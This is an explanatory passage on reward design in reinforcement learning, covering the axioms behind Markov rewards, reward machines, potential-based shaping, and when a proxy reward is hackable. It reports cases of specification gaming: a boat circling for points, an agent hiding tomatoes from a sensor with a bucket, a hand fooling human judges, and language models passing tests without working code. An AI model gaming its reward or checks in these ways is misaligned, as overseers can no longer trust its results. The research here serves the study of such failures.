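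In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when preferences over lotteries amount to maximising the expected value of some number. They needed four axioms, which Bowling and colleagues illustrate with an apple, a banana and some chocolate:

| Axiom | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent | The designer may like an apple and a banana equally, but must have some view of how they compare |
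| Transitivity | Preferences never go round in a circle | Someone who prefers an apple to a banana, and a banana to chocolate, prefers the apple to the chocolate |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better | Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers "apple on heads, chocolate on tails" to "banana on heads, chocolate on tails" |
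| Continuity | Between a better and a worse outcome there is always a break-even gamble | If the apple is best and the chocolate worst, some chance of the apple, with chocolate otherwise, is exactly as good as a certain banana |

Preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u that assigns a number to every history, such that the designer always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The reward for each step can then be the change in utility that the step causes. But that reward may depend on everything that happened before, so it need not be Markov.

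To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, consisting of an observation and an action, and let A and B be two ways in which things might continue. Write t·A for the step followed by A. The axiom requires a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for every A and B, the designer is indifferent between these two lotteries:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
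- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

Setting their expected utilities equal and rearranging gives

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting the same step t before two futures A and B can weaken the preference between them, by a factor γ(t) that depends only on the step, but cannot reverse it. Suppose t is a day's wait, A is a holiday, B is nothing, and γ(t) = 1. One gamble gives an even chance of a wait followed by a holiday, or of nothing. Another gives an even chance of a holiday now, or of a wait with nothing after it. The designer has no preference between the two gambles, because the wait is equally bad whether or not a holiday follows it.

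From here it is a short step to a Markov reward. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and call the utility of the single step r(t). The equation becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A)

Applying this repeatedly to a history of steps t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁) r(t₂) + γ(t₁) γ(t₂) r(t₃) + …, a return whose discount factor can vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms hold if and only if a Markov reward with this kind of discounting represents the preferences. A discount of 1 throughout gives an undiscounted sum, and a discount of 0 ends an episode. The standard model adds the restriction that γ is the same at every step.

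The warehouse robot's task breaks the fifth axiom because the designer prefers a night of recharging after a day of work, but a night of work after a day of recharging. No γ(t) of 0 or more allows the past to reverse a preference in this way. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had earlier proposed a memorylessness axiom, which requires only that a shared past never change the order of preference between two futures. Bowling and colleagues show that, given their other four axioms, this axiom is equivalent to their fifth if γ(t) may also exceed 1.

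"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" specifies exactly which conditions a goal must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold. The paper describes this result as neither an affirmation nor a refutation of the hypothesis, and it leaves open whether sensible goals meet those conditions.

### Sensible goals that don't fit

Skalse and Abate think there are many goals that a Markov reward function cannot express. An earlier version of their argument was titled *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. They ask which rankings of policies a Markov reward can produce, and examine three families of tasks: those that require caution, those with several objectives, and those about what the agent is able to do.

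Most people would take a certain $900,000 over an even chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble is worth more on average. Economists often model this caution with a concave utility function, in which each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can make an agent maximise the expected value of such a function of its original return, for example its logarithm. They show that if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards put every conceivable trajectory in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

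A cautious agent's next choice may depend on what it has already collected. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. Suppose the designer scores a policy by its average total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, so the variance is 0 and the score is 1. The second policy is better, but it requires remembering the first number, and maximising a Markov reward never requires this kind of memory.

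Skalse and Abate's theorem covers every conceivable trajectory, including ones that a particular environment makes impossible. They note that a suitable reward can exist in a tree-shaped environment, where the agent never returns to an earlier state. The designer would have to know the tree in detail to write that reward.

An agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its return satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and breaks only the fifth axiom. People are also cautious in ways that break independence, as in the Allais paradox, which Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) cite in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. Offered either a certain million dollars or a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing, many people take the certain million. Offered either an 11% chance of a million or a 10% chance of five million, many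 of the same people take the chance of five million. The two choices differ only in the outcome of an 89% chance that both options share, which is a million in the first choice and nothing in the second. By independence, this shared outcome shouldn't affect which option people prefer.

Tasks with several objectives are more often hard to express as a reward. Suppose a hospital robot makes a delivery to ward 1 or ward 2 on every step, and the designer judges it by whichever ward gets the worse service. At γ = 0.9, always serving ward 1 gives the wards discounted totals of 10 and 0, and always serving ward 2 gives 0 and 10. Tossing a coin on every step gives 5 and 5 on average, which the designer likes best. But the coin-tosser's visit counts are the average of the other two policies' counts, so under any Markov reward its value is the average of theirs and can't be higher than both.

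Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can combine several objectives only by adding them up with fixed weights. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes judging a policy by its worst objective, counting how many objectives reach a threshold, and giving one objective strict priority over another. It also excludes maximising one objective subject to a minimum for another, and Bowling and colleagues show that such constraints violate both independence and continuity. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem in 1955 about combining individual preferences into group preferences.

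Skalse and Abate call their third family "modal" tasks because they concern what is possible as well as what happens. One example is "you should always be able to return to the start", which a robot can obey without ever going back. In any one environment, the designer can write an ordinary reward for this task by penalising entry to states from which the robot cannot return. But somebody has to identify those states, and they differ from building to building. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward produces the right ranking in every environment, unless the modal part of the task makes no real difference.

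Such instructions are useful when the designer doesn't know the environment well. A robot trained in a simulator to avoid states close to danger has some margin for error if the simulator was slightly wrong, while a robot trained only to avoid the danger itself may have none. Modal tasks also fall outside Bowling and colleagues' framework, even before its axioms are applied, because a history records what the agent did and not what it could have done.

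The remaining objection is to completeness. *Three Dogmas* draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who has argued that some values, such as happiness and justice, may not be comparable. The same might be true of ordinary experiences, such as a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. Incomparability differs from indifference because someone who was indifferent between the walk and the breakfast would choose the walk if it became slightly nicer, whereas someone who can't compare them might still have no answer. A reward gives each a number, which either ranks one above the other or makes them equal. In practice an agent has to do something, and a designer who can't compare the two may be content to let it choose either, but the reward will still contain a comparison that the designer never made.

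I think breaking the fifth axiom should worry a designer least. It isn't irrational to want a robot to work one shift in two. The problem is only that the state omits relevant information about the past, which the designer can add. Adding memory doesn't help someone whose preferences are incomplete, or who wouldn't accept any risk of death for any amount of convenience.

### Adding memory and priorities

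The simplest fix is to let the reward depend on history, but a reward that may depend on all of a long history is hard to write and learn from. A reward machine keeps only the part of the history that matters. It is a small automaton that changes state when chosen events occur and outputs rewards accordingly.

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) gives the example of an agent that must find equipment, then dig up ore, then take it to market. The reward machine starts in one state, moves to a second when the agent finds the equipment, and then moves to a third or fourth depending on whether the agent finds platinum or gold. When the agent reaches the market, the machine gives a reward of 1.1 for platinum or 1 for gold. An agent that goes to market without first finding the equipment gets no reward, even if it found ore.

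If the state includes the machine's state as well as the agent's position, the reward is Markov again, and Q-learning works as before. For the warehouse robot, the machine only has to store what the robot did in the last shift and give a reward of 1 whenever the robot does the opposite. This makes the problem larger, since a machine with four states can quadruple the number of states. The designer also has to know which events the machine should track, although some algorithms infer the machine from experience. Standard reward machines give fixed rewards, so Corazza and colleagues extend them to rewards that vary at random, such as a market price.

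A language model doesn't need such a machine while it writes a single reply, because its state is the whole text and the reward can depend on all of it. Multiple objectives are still a problem, because a reward model must combine accuracy, tact and safety into one number.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops the continuity axiom to handle objectives that the designer would never trade against each other. Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms still have a utility, but it may be a list of numbers instead of one. These lists are compared lexicographically, like words in a dictionary, so the second numbers matter only if the first are equal.

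Shakerinava and colleagues consider an outcome so bad that even the smallest chance of it is worse than any safe alternative. If preferences are also memoryless, two numbers are enough to represent them, the probability of avoiding the bad outcome and the expected reward if the agent avoids it. With discounting, there is still a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. Problems with constraints lack this property, because their best policy may have to choose actions at random and may depend on the starting state.

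Strict priority is a strong requirement, though. If every metre of driving carries some risk of a fatal accident, a car with these preferences would never drive. The second number matters only between options that are exactly equally safe, and such ties are rare in most real settings. Shakerinava and colleagues say that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that allow no trade-off, and that such goals may be uncommon in practice.

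In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare seventeen ways of specifying an objective by the rankings of policies that each can produce. Reward machines, long-run average reward and linear temporal logic (formulas such as "never enter a trap, and eventually reach the market") can each express some task that the other two cannot. The most expressive formalisms, such as an arbitrary ranking of all policies, can express any objective, but the researchers suspect that nobody can optimise them in general.

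Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat this as a choice between languages. On their view, the reward numbers are syntax, and their meaning is the preference over policies that they produce. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions that rank all policies the same way have the same meaning, much as "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" do. One language can be better than another because it can express more meanings or, separately, because it is easier to compute with. Markov reward is easy to compute with, which largely explains why the field uses it.

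Their paper organises the results more than it adds a new one, but one of its examples is relevant to the reward for a known policy. A rat wants a big piece of cheese and a small blue one, and on another occasion the big piece and a small pink one. Averaging its best routes for the two occasions might take it straight to the big piece, missing both small ones. Combining the two goals first, and then finding the best route, gets it all three. Goals combine in a way that behaviours don't, so a designer who specifies only behaviour loses the ability to combine goals like this, even when the behaviour is right.

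### "Reward is enough"

In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made a similar-sounding claim about intelligence rather than about expressing goals. They proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that maximises the food it eats needs perception to find nuts, memory to find them again and some social understanding to deal with other squirrels. They argued that an agent that learned to maximise even a simple reward well, in a rich enough environment, would have to acquire all these abilities.

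"Scalar reward is not enough", a 2022 reply by Peter Vamplew and colleagues, argues that a single number is a poor foundation for general intelligence, and that agents should have several rewards and some way of balancing them. Skalse and Abate describe this case as resting on qualitative arguments and evidence from biology, whereas their own work concerns only which incentives a reward can express. Shakerinava and colleagues report that Vamplew and colleagues also argue that a single reward can encourage unsafe behaviour in safety-critical settings.

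Either claim could be true without the other. An agent might become highly intelligent by maximising a reward that fails to capture what its designer wanted, since finding food would exercise the squirrel's abilities whether or not anyone approved of the result. Every goal might also have a perfect reward that no practical algorithm could learn to maximise. Language models learn a great deal from predicting text before they receive any reward, so reward maximisation is evidently not the only source of such abilities. This does not contradict Silver and his co-authors, who claimed only that it is enough. If they are right, a badly chosen reward would still produce a capable agent, but one that is good at the wrong thing.

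## How written rewards depart from what the designer wanted

Even when a goal has a good reward function, a designer has to find it and write it down. Suppose the designer wants the cleaning robot to "keep the room clean". No program can compute that phrase, so the designer picks something measurable, such as the amount of dust a camera detects. This formula doesn't mention the vase on the floor, so it gives the robot no reason to steer round it. An untrained robot rarely cleans anything by accident, so the designer adds a bonus for each clean-up, which may make it worthwhile for the robot to create messes and clean them up. The robot could also reduce the dust the camera detects by hanging a cloth over the lens.

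A designer can go wrong by rewarding a measurable stand-in for the goal, by leaving out something that matters, by rewarding steps towards the goal, or by relying on a sensor or check that the agent can satisfy without achieving the goal. The best-known cases date from 1998 to 2017. Unlike language models, their agents started with no knowledge of the world and learned only by trial and error in games and simulations. But the cases are simple enough to show exactly how each error works.

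### A measurable stand-in

Most players of the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners try to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes what happened when researchers used the score as the reward. The researchers had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

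The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than any boat could achieve by completing the course normally.

The score may have been a fair measure of how well people race, since people who play a racing game mostly want to win. The agent was not trying to win, so it could get a high score without racing well.

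*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) rebuilt the problem on a small grid. A boat earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and a hidden score counts its net clockwise progress round the track. Stepping back and forth over one arrow earns as much reward as sailing round the track. The researchers trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on this grid for a million steps each, and both learned to step back and forth.

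In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) later tested four language models on the same grid, giving them the grid as text and a list of available actions but not the objective. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and got a hidden score of 48, close to the maximum. GPT-5-mini fell into a two-cell loop and got 13. Çağatan and Zhao call this loop reward hacking, but it earned a visible reward of only 9, against 24 for the model that completed laps, so it looks more like a failure to work out the game than a successful exploit. Telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, so its first score was low partly because it had not been told the goal.

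### Something left out

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. One version of the agent flipped the brick over instead. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that the agent was rewarded for the height of the brick's bottom face, which is much easier to raise by turning the brick upside down than by lifting it.

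A fuller description of a stacked brick would also require its top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. People don't normally mention these conditions when they ask someone to stack bricks, so a designer can easily miss one.

Popov and colleagues describe the error slightly differently, as a reward for grasping that used the wrong reference point on the brick. They list a reward of 0.25 for when the brick is at least 3 cm above the table, and write that this "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". The grasping reward depends on that assumption, which was false when the height was measured at the wrong point. They noticed the problem while they were still designing the reward, and their learned policies went on to stack the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions.

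Leaving something out of a reward gives it a weight of zero. In another of the grids that Leike and colleagues built, a box blocks the way to a goal worth 50 points, and each step deducts 1. The shortest route pushes the box down to where the agent can't move it back. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, so the agent can still move it back. The hidden score deducts 10 for a box stuck in a corner and 5 for one against a wall, but the reward doesn't include the box's position, so saving even one step matters more than where the box ends up. Both trained agents ignored whether they could undo the push.

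*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) writes rewards as lists of logical formulas, each with its own number. For the same grid, it gives 100 for eventually reaching the goal and staying there, and another 100 for never incurring the wall penalty. This makes each requirement easy to see and check, but the second is listed only because someone thought of the box.

### Rewards for progress

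Designers often know that a reward is incomplete or indirect but use it anyway, because the agent can't learn from the right one. Popov and colleagues found that an agent rewarded only for stacking one brick on another never learned the full task, because random movements almost never stack two bricks. Alongside the reward of 1 for the finished stack, they added 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for lifting it, and further rewards that grew as the arm moved closer. Practitioners call such additions shaping rewards.

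The added rewards caused new problems. One agent learned a grip that earned the lifting reward but was unsuitable for stacking. Another held on to the brick and didn't stack it, because the reward for lifting would have stopped before the reward for stacking arrived.

In a classic case, described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent that can barely stay upright is unlikely to reach a distant goal by chance, so they rewarded it for moving closer. In early attempts the agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting reward on the part of each lap that brought it closer to the goal.

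The loop earns more than reaching the goal under such a reward. Suppose the agent earns 1 for every metre it moves closer and loses nothing for moving away, without discounting. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000. Riding in a circle 30 metres across brings the bicycle about 30 metres closer on one half of each lap and takes it equally far away on the other half. Each lap therefore earns about 30, so 34 laps earn more than riding straight to the goal.

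Krakovna and colleagues also put CoastRunners under this heading, treating the targets as encouragement along the way to the finish. Whether the score was a stand-in for racing or a shaping reward depends on what the designers meant it to be, but the agent's circling is the same in either case.

### Shaping that leaves the ranking alone

The loop stops being profitable if moving away costs as much as moving closer earns. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general method. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a rough estimate of how promising that state is. For a step from s to s′, the agent then receives, on top of the original reward, a bonus of

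γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

that is, gamma times the potential of the next state, minus the potential of the current one. Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦ(S₀₊₁) − Φ(S₀)) + (γ²Φ(S₂) − γΦ(S₁)) + (γ³Φ(S₃) − γ²Φ(S₂)) + …

where S₀₊₁ is simply S₁. Every potential after the first appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the leftover term at the far end shrinks to nothing, and the total is −Φ(S₀). The agent's actions have no effect on its starting state, so the bonus changes every policy's value by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

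The cleaning robot shows the difference from an ordinary bonus. Under reward B, which pays 1 for each step that begins in a clean room, cleaning up and then resting is worth 9 and repeated spilling is worth 4.74. Suppose the designer tries to speed up learning with a plain bonus of c for each clean-up. The resting robot cleans up once and the spilling robot has a discounted count of 5.26 clean-ups, so their values become

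Resting: 9 + c

Spilling: 4.74 + 5.26c

The two values are equal at c = 1, and any larger bonus makes spilling optimal. At c = 2, for example, resting is worth 11 and spilling is worth 15.26. The designer has turned a good reward into a bad one by adding a bonus for something the robot does need to do.

Now give the dirty room a potential of 0 and the clean room a potential of 10, still with γ = 0.9:

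| Action | Reward B | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Clean up | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Leave the dirt | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Rest | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| Spill | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |

The bonus for cleaning up is 9, far above the level at which a plain bonus went wrong. But a robot that cleans up and then spills something loses 10 one step later, which discounts to 9. A robot that cleans up and then rests loses 1 on every later step, and these losses also total 9 after discounting. A robot that leaves the dirt gets no bonus. The bonus therefore adds 0 in total to every policy from a dirty start, and the values under reward B remain 9, 4.74 and 0. If the dirty room's potential were 5, every policy's value would be 5 lower.

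Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows something more about the environment, any other kind of added bonus may make a suboptimal policy look best. They traced several well-known shaping "bugs" to such bonuses, and showed how to build potentials from distances and subgoals. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal.

How much the bonus helps depends on the potential. The best potential is the optimal value of each state, which under reward B is 9 for the dirty room and 10 for the clean one. Reward and bonus then add up to 0 for every correct action and −0.9 for every mistake, so the robot can tell which action is better without looking ahead. But a designer who knew those values would already have solved the problem. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) studies a situation much like this one, in which a teacher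 who knows the optimal policy designs a reward to help a learner find it faster. The redesigned reward should keep the optimal policies optimal, be easy to interpret, and give the learner useful information early.

Potential-based shaping preserves the original reward's ranking of policies, even when that ranking is wrong. If it were added to reward A, which rewards clean-ups, repeated spilling would still be optimal. Shaping also cannot replace a missing reward. If the potential depends only on the boat's position on the track, the undiscounted bonuses over a full lap sum to zero, because the lap ends where it began. The designer still needs a correct reward for completing laps. Cutting runs off after a fixed number of steps also disturbs the ranking, because the last potential no longer cancels and the agent gains by finishing in a state with high potential. Setting the final potential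 to 0 fixes this.

The theorem also concerns optimal policies, and training may not find one. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared ordinary and potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot and found that the potential-based version sped up learning only marginally but tolerated changes in the size of the bonus much better. That tolerance is unsurprising. Multiplying an ordinary bonus by ten can change which behaviour is best, but a potential multiplied by ten is still a potential, so the theorem still applies.

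Designers can also help the agent by changing where it starts and leaving the reward as it is. Popov and colleagues began some runs partway through the stacking task, at points taken from the runs of a controller they had already trained. The agent then learned to stack in a million steps of experience while being rewarded only for success. But this method requires a controller or a human demonstrator that can already do at least part of the task.

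### A sensor or check that the agent can satisfy another way

Some rewards are based on the right quantity and still fail, because the program has to measure that quantity and the measurement can be wrong. Leike and colleagues built a grid with tomato plants, which the agent waters by walking over them. On every step, each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out. The reward is the number of tomatoes that appear watered, while a hidden score is based on the number that really are. One cell contains a bucket, and an agent standing there has the bucket over its head, so every tomato looks watered. A2C and Rainbow both learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants.

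The researchers put the bucket there on purpose, so the experiment shows that ordinary learning algorithms exploit such a loophole, but not how often one arises by accident. Krakovna and colleagues describe an accidental case from 2017, in which people watched a simulated hand through a camera and judged whether it had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to grasp the object. Software tests allow the same kind of error, since a language model can sometimes pass them without writing a working program.

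Leike and colleagues raise the objection that the tomato agent did nothing wrong, since it could not be expected to know that the bucket isn't a clever solution, like a sprinkler that waters all the plants at once. Nothing in its observations or its reward distinguishes the two. A more capable learner would find the bucket sooner and have no more reason to leave it. The researchers contrast a faulty reward, which the agent has no incentive to correct, with problems such as a change in the layout of the grid, where an agent that copes better also earns more reward.

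Language models already know about buckets and tomatoes, but they had little chance to apply that knowledge in the text version of the grid. Çağatan and Zhao report that GPT-5-mini got a visible reward of 13.3 and a hidden score of 3.4, which suggests it used the bucket. Qwen3-235B-Instruct got 5.0 on both, so it apparently left the bucket alone. Both models scored far below the best possible, which is about 55 for the visible reward and 15 for the hidden score.

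A system trained in a simulator can exploit the simulator's bugs. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argue that the same underlying problem occurs in the real world, even without simulator bugs, because designers always make assumptions about how a task can and can't be done. The designer of a system that routes traffic, for example, might assume that the routing software has no security holes. Designers often make such assumptions without realising it.

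### What a collection of failures can show

Several of these cases appear in a public list that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, compiled from earlier lists and submissions. Her post *Specification gaming examples in AI* limits the list to behaviour that is clearly a hack, not merely a poor solution, and includes examples from evolutionary algorithms as well as reinforcement learning. By 2020 the list had around 60 entries.

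Such a list shows that these failures happen with many kinds of task and algorithm. Designers can also use it to check whether a new reward has any of the same flaws. It can't show how often reward functions fail, because nobody submits the ones that worked, so sixty failures could come from a hundred reward functions or a hundred thousand.

The entries are not a random sample of failures either. Somebody had to notice the behaviour, recognise it as a hack and think it worth reporting. People are more likely to notice a burning boat going round in circles than a delivery robot that wears out the floor a little faster than necessary, and they might not count the robot's behaviour as a hack even if they did notice it. So the list probably overrepresents spectacular failures. Growth in the list would also be hard to interpret, because it could come from more agents, more capable agents or more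 people looking. Separating those explanations takes a controlled experiment, such as the one in which Alexander Pan and colleagues gave agents of different abilities the same faulty rewards.

A list also gives little sense of how serious each failure was. The flipped brick resulted from a mistake in a draft of the reward, which the researchers fixed. The tomato agent operated only in a simulation.

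Estimating how common errors are requires examining reward functions in general, not just those behind known failures. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Bradley Knox and colleagues collected reward functions from leading publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They applied eight sanity checks wherever the publication gave enough detail, and found flaws in almost all the reward functions.

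One of their checks is whether the reward ranks outcomes as people would in easy comparisons, such as staying parked versus crashing. Another is to calculate how much risk the reward makes acceptable. Suppose, for example, that a car earns 10 for a safe trip, −50 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. If p is the chance of a crash, the expected reward for setting out is 10(1 − p) − 50p, which is positive whenever p is below one in six. This reward would favour driving even if one trip in seven ended in a crash. A designer who didn't do the calculation might miss this, because a penalty of 50 may look severe next to a reward of 10.

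Those checks test only the reward formula, so a car trained on a flawed reward may still drive acceptably, just as a cleaning robot may behave well if it never discovers spilling. The rewards in driving papers are also not representative of reward functions in general, because driving involves unusually many conflicting considerations. The survey does show that experienced researchers publish rewards with errors that a short calculation would have exposed.

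### How designers arrive at a reward

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examines how such errors arise. When a reward for success alone is too sparse to learn from, experts usually find a replacement by trial and error. The researchers tested the effects of this practice in computational experiments and observed experts designing a reward.

The experts tended to score each action in each state by how good it was in isolation. But rewards that look sensible individually can together specify the wrong task. For example, the rewards for the cleaning robot with a plain bonus of 2 make it optimal to keep spilling things, even though it seems right for cleaning up to earn more than resting, since cleaning takes effort and does some good.

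Booth and colleagues also found that designers can overfit a reward by tuning it to one learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works less well with others. Trial and error encourages this because designers see only how the agent they are testing behaves.

Meta-World, a widely used set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, is a larger example of how much depends on the pairing of reward and algorithm. The tasks include opening a drawer and putting an object in a given place. Its creators first designed a reward for picking up and placing an object, then adapted it to the other tasks. A new set of rewards later replaced the originals without proper documentation, and researchers kept comparing results from the two versions as if they were the same. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) trained the same algorithms on both versions.

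On the picking and placing task, the old reward reached about 1,200 per step and the new one never exceeded 10. The new rewards had similar scales across tasks, which makes it easier for one network to estimate values for all of them. The definition of success stayed the same, but the average success rate over ten tasks rose from 26% with the old rewards to 74% with the new ones for the PaCo algorithm, and from 71% to 85% for Soft Modularization. For MAML, a method that learns to adapt quickly to new tasks, the change of rewards made no statistically detectable difference. A designer who tested only one of these algorithms could therefore misjudge how much the choice of reward matters.

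## When improving a proxy reward can make the intended result worse

Designers rarely get a reward exactly right, so it would be useful to know which imperfect rewards are safe to optimise. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a policy change that raises the value under a proxy reward could lower it under the true reward.

They call two rewards hackable if some pair of policies has opposite rankings under them. If J₁ and J₂ are the values under the two rewards, this means there are policies π and π′ for which

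J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two rewards are unhackable if no policy beats another under one reward and loses to it under the other. A tie under either reward doesn't count as a reversal. The cleaning robot's rewards A (for clean-ups) and B (for time in a clean room) are hackable, because repeated spilling beats resting under A and loses to it under B. A robot trained on A that switched from resting to spilling would score higher on A, its proxy, but lose almost half its value under B.

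The definition considers every pair of policies, not only the optimal ones, because nobody can predict which policies a learning algorithm will pass through. Skalse and colleagues give the example of the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. Researchers had studied it for years before one training run produced a cartwheel so successful that it broke the simulator.

Some pairs of rewards are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. A trivial reward gives every policy the same value, so it never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies, but it also gives the agent nothing to learn from. Two equivalent rewards rank all policies identically, so the proxy must match the true reward on every comparison. A simplification is more promising. It turns some of the true reward's differences between policies into ties, keeps the existing ties, and reverses no rankings. A designer might hope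 to write one by ignoring details.

### Cleaning three rooms

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that chooses which rooms of a house to clean. Each room has a fixed reward, and the robot's return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. Rewards are listed in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen. In the first two cases below, the proxy leaves rooms out. In the other two, it ignores differences in how much the rooms matter.

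| True reward | Proxy | Policies in conflict | Proxy values | True values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | None | – | – |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | Attic only; bedroom and kitchen | 1; 0 | 1; 2 |
| (1, 1.5, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | None | – | – |
| (1, 1.5, 3) | (1, 1, 1) | Attic and bedroom; kitchen only | 2; 1 | 2.5; 3 |

In the first case, a policy with a higher proxy value cleans at least one more of the attic and bedroom than the other policy, which can at best tie on true reward by cleaning the kitchen. In the third case, any single room is worth at most 2 and any two rooms at least 2.5, so counting rooms never ranks a worse policy higher. If the kitchen's true reward is raised to 3, it is worth more than the other two rooms together, but counting rooms still ranks cleaning those two above cleaning only the kitchen.

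The third proxy is a simplification because it only adds ties between policies that clean the same number of rooms. The first proxy is unhackable but is not a simplification, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the kitchen when the two have the same true reward.

Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a proxy can omit details if they matter less in total than any single detail it includes. This rule can fail when the included rooms have different values. Suppose cleaning the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 0.7, and the proxy omits the kitchen. The rule allows this because the kitchen is worth less than either of the other rooms. Cleaning only the bedroom beats cleaning the attic and kitchen by 1.5 to 1 under the proxy, but loses by 1.5 to 1.7 under the true reward. The researchers found no simple rule that covers every case, so a designer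 has to compare sets of rooms, and with twenty rooms there are about a million sets.

Ignoring a detail in one situation can also force the designer to ignore it in others. Suppose the designer doesn't care whether the attic is clean as long as the other two rooms are. A reward can express this only by giving the attic a value of 0, so cleaning the attic also adds no reward when the other rooms are dirty.

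Both safe cases assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. They stop being safe if it can choose at random whether to clean a room. In the first case, suppose one robot cleans the attic half the time and nothing else, while another cleans the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen always. The first robot gets more proxy reward than the second (0.5 against 0.4) but less true reward (0.5 against 1.4).

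### Why an imperfect proxy is almost always hackable

Skalse and colleagues' main theorem shows that random policies cause this problem in every environment. The theorem covers any collection of policies that includes an open set. Roughly, a set is open if, for each policy it contains, it also contains every policy with slightly different action probabilities. On such a collection, two non-trivial rewards are either equivalent or hackable.

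The proof relies on value being linear in visit counts. For the cleaning robot, the achievable visit counts form a triangle, and an open set of policies fills a patch of it. Each point in the patch lies on a line along which the value under the first reward is constant. Since that reward isn't trivial, its value is higher on one side of the line and lower on the other. The second reward has a corresponding line through the same point.

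If the two lines cross, they cut the patch into four wedges. In one of the wedges, every policy has a higher value than the starting point under the first reward and a lower value under the second, so the rewards are hackable. They are also hackable if the lines coincide and the values rise on opposite sides. In the only remaining case, the lines coincide and both values rise on the same side. Because the values are linear, this agreement extends from the patch to the whole triangle, so the two rewards rank all policies identically. The same argument works with more states and actions, with planes or their higher-dimensional counterparts replacing the lines.

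The cleaning robot shows how such a reversal can hide behind a correct optimum. Suppose the true reward is B and the proxy adds a plain bonus of 0.5 for each clean-up. This bonus is too small to make spilling optimal, and the proxy ranks resting, spilling and leaving the dirt in the right order. But consider a hesitant robot that cleans a dirty room with probability one in six on each step, and rests once the room is clean:

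| Behaviour | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|
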